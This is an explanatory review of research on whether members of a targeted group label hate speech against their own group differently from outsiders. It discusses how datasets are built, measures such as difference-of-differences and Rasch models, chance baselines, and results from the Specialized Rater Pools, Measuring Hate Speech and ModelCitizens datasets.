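# Do members of targeted groups label hate speech against their own group differently?

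## How hate speech is labelled and why it may matter who does it

Hate speech is speech that attacks people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion, a race or a sex. Social media companies and researchers try to find it with software that learns from examples people have already judged. A hate speech dataset is a large file of these examples, each a comment with a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". The people who judge the comments are raters (many papers call them annotators). The group that a comment attacks or is about is its target group. A rater who says they belong to that group is an in-group rater for that comment, and any other rater is an out-group rater. A Muslim woman, for example, is an in-group rater for an insult to Muslims and an out-group rater for an insult to gay men.

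If raters inside and outside the targeted group judge the same comment differently, who the raters are partly determines what the software learns to treat as hate.

### From a comment to a label

Few comments in a random sample of online talk contain hate speech, so researchers usually target their searches. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets in 36 languages. Researchers built 73 of them by searching for keywords or hashtags, 26 by collecting comments posted on pages or forums where hate was likely, and 25 by following particular users (some combined these methods). The collection method limits what raters can disagree about. A search for slurs misses contempt expressed in polite words and picks up reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves without contempt.

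The next step is to choose raters. Some teams train a handful of people to judge every comment. Others pay crowd workers to do short tasks through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk; Wang and colleagues counted 29 datasets of this kind. One of them, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, holds 135,556 labels from 8,472 raters on 39,565 social media posts, according to *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024). The average rater judged about 17 posts, and the average post had about 3.5 raters. With so few raters, a post can easily have none from a small group. If 5% of the raters belonged to a minority and posts were assigned at random, a post with four raters would have less than a one-in-five chance of reaching even one member of that minority.

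In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, raters said that a post contained hate, that it did not, or that they were unsure. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked raters how offensive and how racist a post was, on scales that ran up to 5. They did not define hate speech because they wanted the raters' own perceptions. Researchers call such instructions descriptive. Prescriptive instructions give raters rules to apply whether or not they agree with them. Group membership would presumably matter less under prescriptive instructions, though a rater still has to recognise an insult before applying a rule to it.

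Dataset makers must then combine several answers about one comment into a single label, a step that researchers call aggregation. In 48 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, they used a simple majority vote. In 27 they brought in more raters, and in nine they discarded comments on which raters disagreed. Differences of degree are often lost as well. For its experiments, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) converted a score of 0 to "not hate" and any score above 0 to "hate", which made the results comparable with those of other models. A rater who found a comment slightly hateful and one who found it extremely hateful are then counted as agreeing.

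Finally, a classifier, a program that assigns labels or scores to new comments, learns to imitate the combined labels. One widely used classifier is Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) covers 241 research papers that used or examined it. In 29 of them, researchers used its scores to remove text from language models' training data, and in 61 they used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), but language models trained on the filtered text may well remain in use after that.

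### Hate speech, toxicity and identity attack

According to the United Nations, international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The UN's *Understanding hate speech* defines it as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group on the basis of who they are, but notes that this is not a legal definition. It is also broader than incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, which international law does prohibit.

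Dataset makers therefore decide for themselves how to define hate speech. Of the 135 datasets in the Wang survey, 71 used an earlier definition, 41 introduced a new one and 23 had none. In *HatePRISM*, Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) examined 38 dataset papers and found that 66% gave a clear definition and only 16% had checked it against national law.

Toxicity is a different idea. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This is a matter of manners and of the effect on a conversation, and no group need come into it. Perspective has a separate score for identity attack, which means a negative or hateful comment aimed at someone because of their identity. (The documentation of garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, repeats this wording.)

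An invented comment shows how toxicity, identity attack and hate speech can differ: "Deaf people are lovely, but nobody should leave a child alone with one." A rater who thinks about manners may well call it non-toxic, because the tone is friendly and no word is rude. It is an identity attack, since it declares people unfit for a task because they are deaf. Whether it is hate speech depends on the definition. It fits the United Nations' wording, because it is discriminatory about a group, but it does not count under a rule that requires a call for hostility or violence. Three raters who agree about the comment could thus give different answers because they were asked different questions. A gap between groups on a toxicity question need not reappear on a hate speech question, and vice versa.

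### Which way might the difference run?

People are commonly expected to rate attacks on their own group as worse than outsiders do. They bear the consequences, may have heard the same line many times, and may notice a hint that others miss. For example, a deaf mother who has had to defend her fitness as a parent is unlikely to read the invented comment as a compliment.

There is also good reason to expect in-group raters to be more lenient, at least towards comments from inside the group. They know how the group talks, so they can recognise teasing or solidarity where an outsider sees only a forbidden word. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, cite earlier research in which the classifier Perspective was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. A classifier can misjudge a comment because of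 a single word, whoever labelled its examples. The result still illustrates how in-group talk can be misread.

Both expectations are about whether members of the targeted group give higher or lower scores on average, but their labels could also differ in other ways. Suppose deaf and hearing raters score comments from 0 (harmless) to 4 (hateful). If the deaf raters average 3 and the hearing raters average 2, this shows that the deaf raters are stricter on these comments.

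But the averages can match while the groups disagree about which comments are harmful. Say the deaf raters give the remark about children a 4 and a crude joke about hearing aids a 1, and the hearing raters do the reverse. Both groups average 2.5. Comparing only the averages would show no difference, but a moderator who followed the deaf raters would delete one comment and one who followed the hearing raters would delete the other.

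The members of one group can also disagree more than those of another. Four deaf raters might score the joke 0, 0, 4 and 4, while four hearing raters might all score it 2. Both groups average 2, but none of the deaf raters gave that score, so it would be odd to report it as what deaf people think.

Differences are hardest to detect when raters give the same rating for different reasons. A deaf rater may give the remark about children a 3 because she knows where such remarks lead, while a hearing rater may give it a 3 because he believes the person who set the task wants generalisations flagged. They might rate the next comment differently. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), which covers two studies of crowd workers who labelled sexist and misogynistic tweets, notes that comparing ratings with questionnaire answers gives limited insight into how workers reached a rating or whether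 they tried to set their personal beliefs aside. This limits most of the evidence about group membership, because large datasets usually contain only ratings and a questionnaire.

### Bias, noise or expertise

Hate speech has no true label independent of somebody's judgement, so raters can't settle a disagreement by checking again, as they could if they were counting birds in a photograph. A rulebook can settle whether a rater applied the rules, but people wrote those rules, and other people would have written different ones. As a result, researchers have given the same gap between raters quite different names, and each name carries an assumption.

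Anyone who calls the gap noise assumes that every comment has one correct label and that raters miss it at random, so combining enough answers should cancel the errors. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic, describes this assumption as the traditional basis for building datasets. If it is right, the errors should matter less as ratings accumulate. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this on a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. Noise is an even poorer description of a gap between groups. If hearing raters regularly see no insult where deaf raters see one, adding more hearing raters only makes the hearing raters' answer look more certain, whether or not it is correct.

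"Bias" suggests a lean away from some reference point. Sap and colleagues explicitly use the word both in a neutral sense, for any skew or variation in ratings, and for harm to a group, as when raters or classifiers flag ordinary African American English as toxic. Readers easily confuse the two senses. Without an agreed reference point, people can also accuse in-group raters of bias for being too close to the matter, or out-group raters for being too far from it.

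Those who speak of expertise assume that there is something to know about an insult and that members of the target group are more likely to know it. Goyal and colleagues lean this way when they write that raters who identify with the subjects of the comments can provide "more nuanced ratings" than raters chosen at random. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) leans the same way, criticising hate speech studies for relying on raters who may not know the subject and may be influenced by stereotypes. The idea is plausible for coded insults, where an outsider may not know a fact needed to understand the comment. It is weaker where everyone understands the comment but people disagree about how bad it is. It is also weaker when members of the group disagree with one another, since belonging to the group does not settle which of them is right.

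Researchers who hold a newer position, perspectivism, keep the individual ratings and what they know about the raters instead of combining the ratings into a single answer. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) takes a strong form of this position, treating each rating as a valid expression of one person's perspective. Taken literally, this would make a rating valid even if the rater misread the comment or clicked at random. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) avoids this problem by separating disagreement that better task design could resolve from disagreement that follows the raters' identities and will persist. It concedes that the boundary between tasks with a single right answer and tasks without one is still poorly defined.

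Researchers can therefore measure the direction and size of a gap between groups' ratings, but they cannot tell from the ratings alone which group is right.

### When the rater became a research question

Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) was one of the first studies to focus on the rater's background. Waseem had feminist and anti-racist activists label tweets for racism and sexism and compared their labels with those of crowd workers. The crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better than those trained on the crowd workers' labels.

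The first result is a reason not to assume that people who care most about prejudice will see it everywhere. But Waseem chose the activists for their knowledge, not their group membership, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The second result is less decisive than it sounds, because a classifier can score well on consistent labels whether or not they are right. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues examined membership more directly. They formed separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who were neither, and had all three label the same comments.

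Most dataset makers have not recorded enough about their raters to allow such a comparison. In the 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues found that 78 of the 135 datasets, or 58%, came with no information about who the raters were. Age and gender were the most common details, at 33 datasets each, followed by language at 32. Only 16 datasets came with the raters' race or ethnicity and six with their sexual orientation, although race and sexuality are among the most common grounds for attack. Seven came with information on whether the raters had earlier experience with the subject, social media or online abuse, and three with their political leanings. Even these counts overstate how many datasets could be used for the comparison, because a paper that describes only the pool as a whole does not let anyone connect a particular rating to a particular rater.

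The count is too low by at least one, though. Wang and colleagues list the 2020 paper behind the Measuring Hate Speech corpus among those without rater demographics, but the public version of the corpus includes the raters' race, gender, sexuality, age, education and political ideology, along with the groups each post targets.

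## How an own-group difference is measured

Suppose deaf raters score a set of comments about deaf people at 3.6 on average, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (hateful), and hearing raters score the same comments at 3.3. The raw gap is 0.3. Deaf people may be stricter about insults to deaf people, or the deaf raters in this study may be stricter about everything because they happen to be older or less used to rough talk online. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know how both sets of raters score comments about other groups.

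Say the deaf raters average 2.5 on comments about other groups and the hearing raters average 2.3. The deaf raters are 0.2 stricter even when the comment has nothing to do with deafness, so only the remaining 0.1 has to do with the target. That remainder is the own-group effect. Statisticians call it a difference of differences:

own-group effect = (3.6 − 3.3) − (2.5 − 2.3) = 0.1

The raw gap and the own-group effect can have opposite signs. If deaf raters averaged 3.0 and hearing raters 3.2 on comments about deaf people, but 2.0 and 2.5 on other comments, the raw gap would be −0.2 and the own-group effect +0.3. These deaf raters are more lenient than hearing raters on both sets of comments, but the difference is smaller when the target is their own group. The raw gap is the measure needed to find out how the labels would change with different raters, while the own-group effect is needed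 to find out whether membership itself matters.

Researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression, an equation that predicts each rating from facts about the rater and the comment:

rating = m + a·G + b·T + c·(G × T) + u + v + error

G is 1 for a deaf rater and 0 for a hearing one. T is 1 for a comment about deaf people and 0 for any other. The product G × T is 1 only when a deaf rater judges a comment about deaf people, so its coefficient c, the interaction term, is the own-group effect. In the first example, m is 2.3, a is 0.2 (general strictness), b is 1.0 (comments about deaf people were worse on the whole) and c is 0.1. The last two terms account for individual raters and comments: u is one rater's habit of scoring higher or lower than the rest of their group, and v is how much worse one comment is than others of its kind. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024), a study of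 how people see and respond to online hate, includes both terms and a variable for whether the rater's identity matches the target. However, each participant saw only three posts, which gives little data for estimating each rater's habit.

The result also depends on which "other comments" the researcher picks. If they are all remarks about the weather, both groups will score them 1, and the whole gap of 0.3 will look like an own-group effect, even if the deaf raters would have been just as strict about an insult to Muslims. The same problem arises if the comments are so hateful that everyone scores them 5. The fairest comparison is with attacks of about the same severity on other groups.

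### Odds ratios

Averaging ratings assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. In the study by Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic", and nobody knows whether the step from "not toxic" to "unsure" equals the step from "toxic" to "very toxic". Ordinal regression uses only the order of the answers. It compares groups by their odds of answering on the more toxic side of each cut-off between answers, and usually assumes that the ratio of the groups' odds is the same at every cut-off.

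Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In that study, the odds of a toxic rating from the control pool were 0.957 times those from the LGBTQ pool. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, control raters would call 19.3% toxic. Few moderators would notice a difference this small, but it is statistically significant because the dataset holds 382,500 sets of answers.

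On this scale, the own-group effect is a ratio of odds ratios. If the odds of a toxic rating are 1.5 times as high for deaf raters as for hearing raters on comments about deaf people, and 1.2 times as high on other comments, the own-group effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. This figure can't be calculated from the regression by Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, which has a term for the rater's pool but no term for the combination of pool and subject. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the researchers sampled the rest to mention neither, so an odds ratio for the whole set combines a pool's general strictness with any own-group effect.

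### The Rasch model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that examiners use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the student. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, applied one of its members, the Rasch model, to hate speech. Their raters answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. For two neighbouring answers on a question's scale, k and the one below it, the model is:

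log (probability of k / probability of k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is high for genocide because few comments go that far. The rater's severity is α, and τ reflects how rare answer k is compared with the answer below it. A rater with a high α tends to rate comments as less hateful, like an examiner who rarely gives high marks. Severity in this sense is the reverse of general strictness as defined above.

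For a comment with θ = 1.5 and a question with δ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 for a rater with α = 0, so the odds of the higher answer over the lower one are e^0.5, or about 1.65. For a rater with α = 1, it is −0.5 and the odds drop to about 0.61, so this rater leans towards the lower answer for the same comment.

The model can separate how hateful a comment is from how strict a rater is only if raters score some of the same comments. If one person rated only insults and another only harmless comments, their average scores wouldn't show which of them was stricter. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore gave each rater 26 comments, including six drawn from a reference set shared by all raters.

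They also removed raters whose answers were much more random or much more uniform than the model predicted, who had extreme severities, who worked too fast, or who failed other checks, leaving 8,472 of 11,143 raters. Much of this is ordinary quality control. But the model assigns each person only one level of severity, so the answers of a rater who reacts strongly to attacks on their own group and mildly to everything else will appear inconsistent. The filter may therefore have removed some of the people with the strongest own-group effect.

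When a rater's severity changes with the kind of comment, measurement specialists call this differential rater functioning. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked for it in several ways. In one analysis, they fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, holding the difficulty of the questions fixed. This gave each rater two severities. The rater's "lean" is the severity for white targets minus the severity for Black targets, so a positive lean means that the rater is quicker to see hate when the target is Black. The gap between the typical lean of Black raters and that of white raters is again the difference of differences. Calculating it requires raters who judged both kinds of comment, and 4,276 of them had.

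They also kept all the comments in one model and added a term for each pairing of an individual rater with a target group. Most of these terms were indistinguishable from zero, as expected when each person has judged only a handful of comments about each group. To pool the evidence, they replaced individual raters with their racial groups. Eight rater groups and eight target groups give 64 terms, and the eight in which rater and target match are own-group effects. Each term adjusts the odds of a higher rating after accounting for the comment's hatefulness and the rater's own severity, so it corresponds to c in the regression. A value of 0.1 multiplies those odds by about 1.1.

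### Intensity and prevalence

A simpler approach is to pair each label from an in-group rater with a label that an out-group rater gave to the same comment, and count how the pairs fall. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* works in this way. An invented table for 100 pairs on comments about deaf people might look like this:

| | Hearing rater: not hate | Hearing rater: unsure | Hearing rater: hate |
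|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaf rater: not hate** | 50 | 3 | 7 |
| **Deaf rater: unsure** | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Deaf rater: hate** | 12 | 3 | 16 |

In 70 pairs the two raters agree. In 19 the deaf rater gives the more hateful label (4 + 12 + 3), and in 11 the hearing rater does (3 + 7 + 1). Bias intensity is the balance among the disagreements, and bias prevalence is the share of all pairs that disagree:

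intensity = (19 − 11) / (19 + 11) = 0.27

prevalence = (19 + 11) / 100 = 0.30

Intensity runs from −1, when the in-group rater gives the milder label in every disagreement, to +1, when that rater always gives the harsher one. Intensity has to be read together with prevalence. If 1,000 pairs contain only ten disagreements and the deaf rater is harsher in nine of them, the intensity is 0.8 but the prevalence is 1%, so the labels barely differ.

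Both figures are raw gaps. *Human and LLM Biases* compares in-group raters with everyone else on posts about the in-group, so a group that is strict about everything will have a positive intensity. Showing an own-group effect requires comparing that intensity with the group's intensity on posts about other groups.

The published procedure also gives some comments far more weight than others, because it counts every possible pair of raters on a comment. A comment rated by one deaf and one hearing person adds a single pair, while one rated by a hundred of each adds 10,000. Comments in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus have few raters on average, but the standard deviation of the number of raters is 27, so a few comments with very many raters can largely determine the results in a table.

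### Missed harm and amplified harm

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected three in-group and three out-group ratings for each post, on a scale from 1 to 5, and counted a score above 3 as toxic. They called a post a missed harm if only the in-group found it toxic, and an amplified harm if only the out-group did.

If 100 posts contain 8 missed harms and 12 amplified harms, the groups disagree on 20% of posts, and the in-group calls four fewer posts toxic than the out-group does. These counts give the same prevalence and intensity measures as before, with a prevalence of 0.20 and an intensity of (8 − 12) / 20 = −0.2. Using the terms "missed" and "amplified" also assumes that the in-group is right.

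The cut-off also matters. If one side rates a post 3 and the other rates it 4, that counts as a disagreement, while a 1 and a 3 count as agreement even though those scores are further apart. Suvarna and colleagues reasonably chose the cut-off that produced the highest agreement between raters, but a different one could change which posts appear as missed or amplified.

### How chance imitates a group difference

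Suvarna and colleagues report that in-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how often two panels drawn from the same group would disagree.

Imagine that every rater, whoever they are, calls a certain comment toxic with probability p. A panel of three calls it toxic if at least two of them do. The chance that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three do is p³. Together these give

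q = 3p² − 2p³

Two panels disagree when one says toxic and the other does not. This can happen in two ways, each with probability q(1 − q), so the chance of disagreement is 2q(1 − q). Even with no group differences in the calculation, that chance is 19% at p = 0.2 and 46% at p = 0.4.

In real data, p varies from comment to comment. If half the comments have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.7, the average is still 0.4, but the panels will disagree on about 20% of comments, compared with 46% if every comment had p = 0.4. If everyone agreed about every comment, the figure would be zero. The average level of toxicity is therefore not enough to tell whether 27.5% is above or below what chance alone would produce.

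When the panels are the same size and come from the same population, chance should produce missed and amplified harms equally often in the long run. A marked imbalance between the two is therefore better evidence of a group difference than the total number of disagreements. Chance will still produce some imbalance. If the panels disagree about 100 unrelated comments, finding 40 to 60 of one type is not unusual.

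Panels of unequal size break this symmetry. Suppose each comment in a dataset has one in-group rater and three out-group raters, as can easily happen when the group is a small minority. At p = 0.2, the single rater labels a comment toxic 20% of the time, but the majority vote of the other three is toxic only about 10% of the time. Missed harm is then 18% and amplified harm 8%. The in-group appears to see harm that the out-group overlooks, even though all four raters are interchangeable and the gap comes entirely from the majority vote.

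To measure a difference between deaf and hearing raters, a researcher first needs to know how much raters within each group disagree. The researcher divides the hearing raters at random into two panels of equal size, counts how often the panels disagree, and repeats this many times. The same is done with the deaf raters, who may be more or less divided among themselves. Only disagreement between deaf and hearing raters beyond these levels counts as a group difference. Panels of three require six raters from one group for each comment, more than most datasets have. With three raters from each group, the researcher can instead shuffle the group labels among the raters and recount, keeping all of each person's ratings together. Either check can show that the groups differ, but the researcher must repeat it on comments about other targets to separate an own-group effect from general strictness.

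Two papers from 2023 use baselines of this kind. *GRASP*, a framework for analysing disagreement, compares agreement inside a group with agreement between that group and everyone else, and tests whether the difference is significant. In one of its examples, raters aged 18 to 30 from one region agreed less with one another (0.063) than with outsiders (0.100), so belonging to this group did not indicate a shared view. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* compares models that predict individual toxicity ratings partly from the rater's gender, age, education or sexuality with the same models using randomly assigned groups. The real groups gave no significant advantage. For women, the average scores were 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. This experiment tested how well group membership predicts ratings in general, so it could have missed a modest own-group effect on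 a subset of comments.

### Small groups, many tests and repeated raters

When a group has few raters, a few unusual people can shift its average. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has 3,350 Christian raters but only 56 Muslim, 37 Hindu and 28 Pacific Islander raters. The Muslim raters labeled about 17 posts each, which gives about 950 labels spread across every kind of target.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to estimate how many ratings are needed to tell two models apart by comparing them with human judgements. With 1,000 items and one common measure of error, significance required at least 25 raters per item. Comparing groups of people is a different task, so the figure does not apply directly, but three raters from each group is far fewer.

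Datasets that record many groups create a different problem, because with many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. *Human and LLM Biases* covers 1,950 combinations of rater and target characteristics. At its significance threshold of 10%, about 195 of them would look significant even if no group differed from any other. It therefore uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. The smallest p-value has to fall below 0.1 / 1,950, or about 0.00005, and the threshold rises slightly for each p-value after that. Another safeguard is to check whether a pattern reappears in a different part of the data. *Who and What?* (2026) does this with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and a dataset of offensiveness ratings. Five of the seven effects that reappeared concerned the language of the comments, such as whether they contained hateful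 words.

If a researcher treats every rating as a separate piece of evidence, the p-values will be too small, and correcting for many tests will not fix this. Fifty deaf raters who judge 20 comments each produce 1,000 ratings, but a strict rater's strictness affects all 20 of their ratings. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 ratings carry about as much information on the group's average as 208 ratings by 208 different people. (The standard formula divides 1,000 by 1 + 19 × 0.2.) The problem is smaller for the own-group effect, since a rater who judges both kinds of comment serves as their own comparison, but it remains because people also differ in how strongly they react to attacks on their group.

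According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), p-values rise when the analysis accounts for how each rater behaves across items. On one error measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues included rater and comment identifiers in their regression, but the overall test had three degrees of freedom, too few for a separate level for each of several hundred raters, so their p-values are probably too small.

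### The choice of comments

Group membership can change a label only when a comment can be read in more than one way, so the measured difference depends partly on which comments a study uses. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of whether prompting raters to reflect on their identity changes their labels, uses posts that contain no slurs or calls for harm and could pass for policy concerns or claims of fact. A rater's background is most likely to change the reading of such posts, so the study treats its effect sizes as an upper limit for ordinary comments. To spare their raters, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues drew only 30% of their comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6 for toxicity. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus was built to include many very hateful comments, and Suvarna and colleagues started from statements written by a language model. A larger gap in one of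 these datasets than in another may therefore reflect only the choice of comments.

Which comments count as being about a group can depend on the raters. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the raters themselves marked the groups each comment targeted, and their agreement on this, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.60 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. If deaf raters are more likely than others to notice that a veiled remark is about deaf people, the set of comments marked as about deaf people will contain more remarks that deaf raters noticed. Some of the own-group effect would then come from how the comments were selected.

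### The question and the form

A person can find a comment toxic without being offended by it, or can be unoffended but sure that it would hurt someone else. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues asked about toxicity in general, regardless of who might be put off by the comment. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group. In-group raters can answer that question by consulting their own reactions, while out-group raters have to guess at other people's. A gap between the two groups' ratings may show that out-group raters guess badly, even if both groups would be equally offended themselves.

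*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) separately asked people of different political loyalties what offends them and what they think would offend the other side. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement within and between groups, both for raters' own views and for their predictions about others. A dataset that records only one of these judgments cannot be used to measure the other. Definitions add further variation. *D3CODE* (2024), a dataset on offensiveness across cultures, gave half its participants a definition of extremely offensive language and left the other half to use their own. It also let participants answer that they did not understand a message. This option matters for coded insults, because a rater who misses the point would otherwise have to call the comment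 harmless.

The layout of the form affects answers too, even when the wording stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 raters to five versions of a form, all with the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. When hate speech and offensive language appeared as options on one screen, raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When they went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language, they marked 33.5%. Kern and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech if that question came first and 39.3% if it came second. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) extends the 2023 experiment to seven language models, which labelled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs.

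Kern and colleagues also compared the most common label among three raters using one form with the most common label among three raters using another. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Some of that disagreement must come from the chance variation between small panels described above, but measuring how much would require two panels using the same form. The difference in overall percentages is stronger evidence because it is based on about 9,000 ratings per form, and the tests accounted for repeated ratings by the same person.

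If every rater uses the same form, its layout should raise or lower both groups' ratings together and mostly cancel out of the own-group effect. The form is more likely to distort the effect when it treats in-group raters differently or reminds them of their identity. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues told their raters, for good ethical reasons, that they were using identity to form the pools. A gay man who knows he was hired as an LGBTQ rater may answer as he thinks a representative should. Kern and colleagues avoided this reminder by asking for demographic details only at the end. *Activating the Annotator* describes an experiment in which one group of raters answers identity questions before labelling and the other answers them afterwards. The first group also goes through three extra stages, so a difference between the groups could not be attributed to question order alone.

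## What datasets that match raters to targets found

Three large public datasets record who the raters are and which group each comment is about, but their results conflict. In Specialized Rater Pools, LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than others to call comments toxic. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Black and white raters each reacted more strongly to attacks on their own race. In ModelCitizens, Black raters, LGBTQ raters and women rated posts about their own groups lower than outsiders did. The researchers chose different comments, asked different questions and compared raters in different ways, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

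### News comments rated by three pools

Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues built Specialized Rater Pools from Civil Comments, a set of about two million reader comments from news sites. They sampled 8,500 comments that mentioned African Americans, 8,500 that mentioned LGBTQ people and 8,500 meant to mention neither. Not all the comments that mention a group attack it. Some defend the group or discuss a news story, and some are probably by its members. The researchers wanted both kinds, but acknowledge that they could not easily tell them apart.

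An outside company recruited English-speaking raters aged 18 to 35 in the United States for the African American, LGBTQ and control pools. Raters who were both African American and LGBTQ went into only one pool. The researchers asked the company to keep the proportion of these raters close to that in the population, so up to 20% of the LGBTQ pool could also be African American.

All candidates first took the same 50-question toxicity test. They saw an explanation after each wrong answer and needed at least 75% to pass, and the company then chose the most accurate. Those selected had learned, or already shared, much of the researchers' idea of toxicity, which probably narrowed the differences between the pools. The researchers kept ambiguous comments about African Americans and LGBTQ people out of the test to avoid teaching candidates how to answer in the cases they wanted to study.

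Five people from each pool rated every comment, for a total of 15 ratings per comment. They rated its toxicity on a four-level scale, then judged whether it was an identity attack, an insult, profanity or a threat, choosing from three answers for each. The researchers also provided a chat room for support, where raters could discuss the task. If raters compared answers there, their ratings are not fully independent.

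On average, the pools differed very little. The odds of a toxic rating from the control pool were 0.957 times those from the LGBTQ pool and 0.986 times those from the African American pool, and the latter gap could be due to chance. The gaps for identity attacks were wider and statistically significant, with odds ratios of 0.905 against the LGBTQ pool and 0.942 against the African American pool. If LGBTQ raters labeled 20% of comments as identity attacks, control raters would label about 18.5%.

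African American raters were slightly more likely than the control pool to see an identity attack in a comment but slightly less likely to see an insult (the control pool's odds were 1.066 times theirs). LGBTQ raters were more likely than the control pool to choose each of the five labels. The odds differed most for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American pool, but threats were rare. If African American raters labeled 2.8% of comments as threats, control raters would label 2.0% as threats.

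The researchers hypothesized about how each group would label comments related to its own community. But their regressions combine comments on all subjects, so they cannot isolate an own-group effect.

The pools differed more on individual comments than in their overall averages. The African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did on 12.5%, on a scale with a range of three points. The differences went in both directions about equally often, so they mostly cancelled out in the overall averages.

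Some of this disagreement must be due to chance. If every rater were equally likely to answer "toxic" or "not toxic", two panels of five from the same population would differ by at least a point on about 11% of comments. Chance presumably accounts for less than that, because raters agree about many comments. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues did not compare two panels from the same pool, so the size of the group difference remains unknown.

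They report that 71% of the comments with large disagreement mention an identity, compared with about 50% of the comments where the pools' average ratings matched exactly. They take this as support for using in-group raters on such comments. The support is weaker than it seems, because about two-thirds of the whole set mentions one of the two groups by design, so 71% is only a little above the overall rate. Comments that mention race or sexuality are also more often contentious, and contentious comments divide any two panels of raters.

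When the pools disagreed strongly, the control pool more often found comments toxic. In disputes with the African American pool, the control pool put 7.2% of the comments on the toxic side of the scale, compared with 4.5% for the African American pool. In disputes with the LGBTQ pool, the control pool put 6.6% there and the LGBTQ pool 5.3%. The apparent conflict with the odds ratios may arise because they use every rating, including the many from comments on which the pools differed little. LGBTQ raters could be slightly stricter across the whole set while control raters were stricter on a few disputed comments.

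Three of the disputed comments illustrate the pools' disagreements. One complained that a news story had not mentioned that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All five African American raters found it toxic, but none of the control raters did. Another said sarcastically that a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All five control raters found it toxic, but no African American rater did. The third read, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters found it toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did.

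African American raters may have recognised a familiar insinuation in the first comment, and the control raters may have misread the other two, but the raters did not give reasons. These comments also come from the 100 with the largest differences, and chance alone produces some unanimous splits in a dataset of this size. If a tenth of all the comments were evenly contested, about five would completely divide two interchangeable panels of five.

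### Own race in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is better suited to finding an own-group effect, because the same people judged attacks on many groups. The raters were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, including 6,373 who were white, 791 Black, 560 Latino and 552 Asian. They judged posts that appeared on Twitter, Reddit and YouTube between March and August 2019. The last of the ten questions they answered was whether the post contained hate speech, which the form defined as "bias-motivated, hostile and malicious language" aimed at people because of innate characteristics.

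Sachdeva and colleagues started with two comments that more than 50 people had rated. The first used obscene insults to tell a Black woman to shut up. Black raters found it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white raters did, although both groups gave similar answers about violence. The second claimed that men, unlike women, have to be funny to find sexual partners. Women found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups agreed that it was not hate speech. A dataset that recorded only whether raters considered the comment hate speech would have shown no difference between them.

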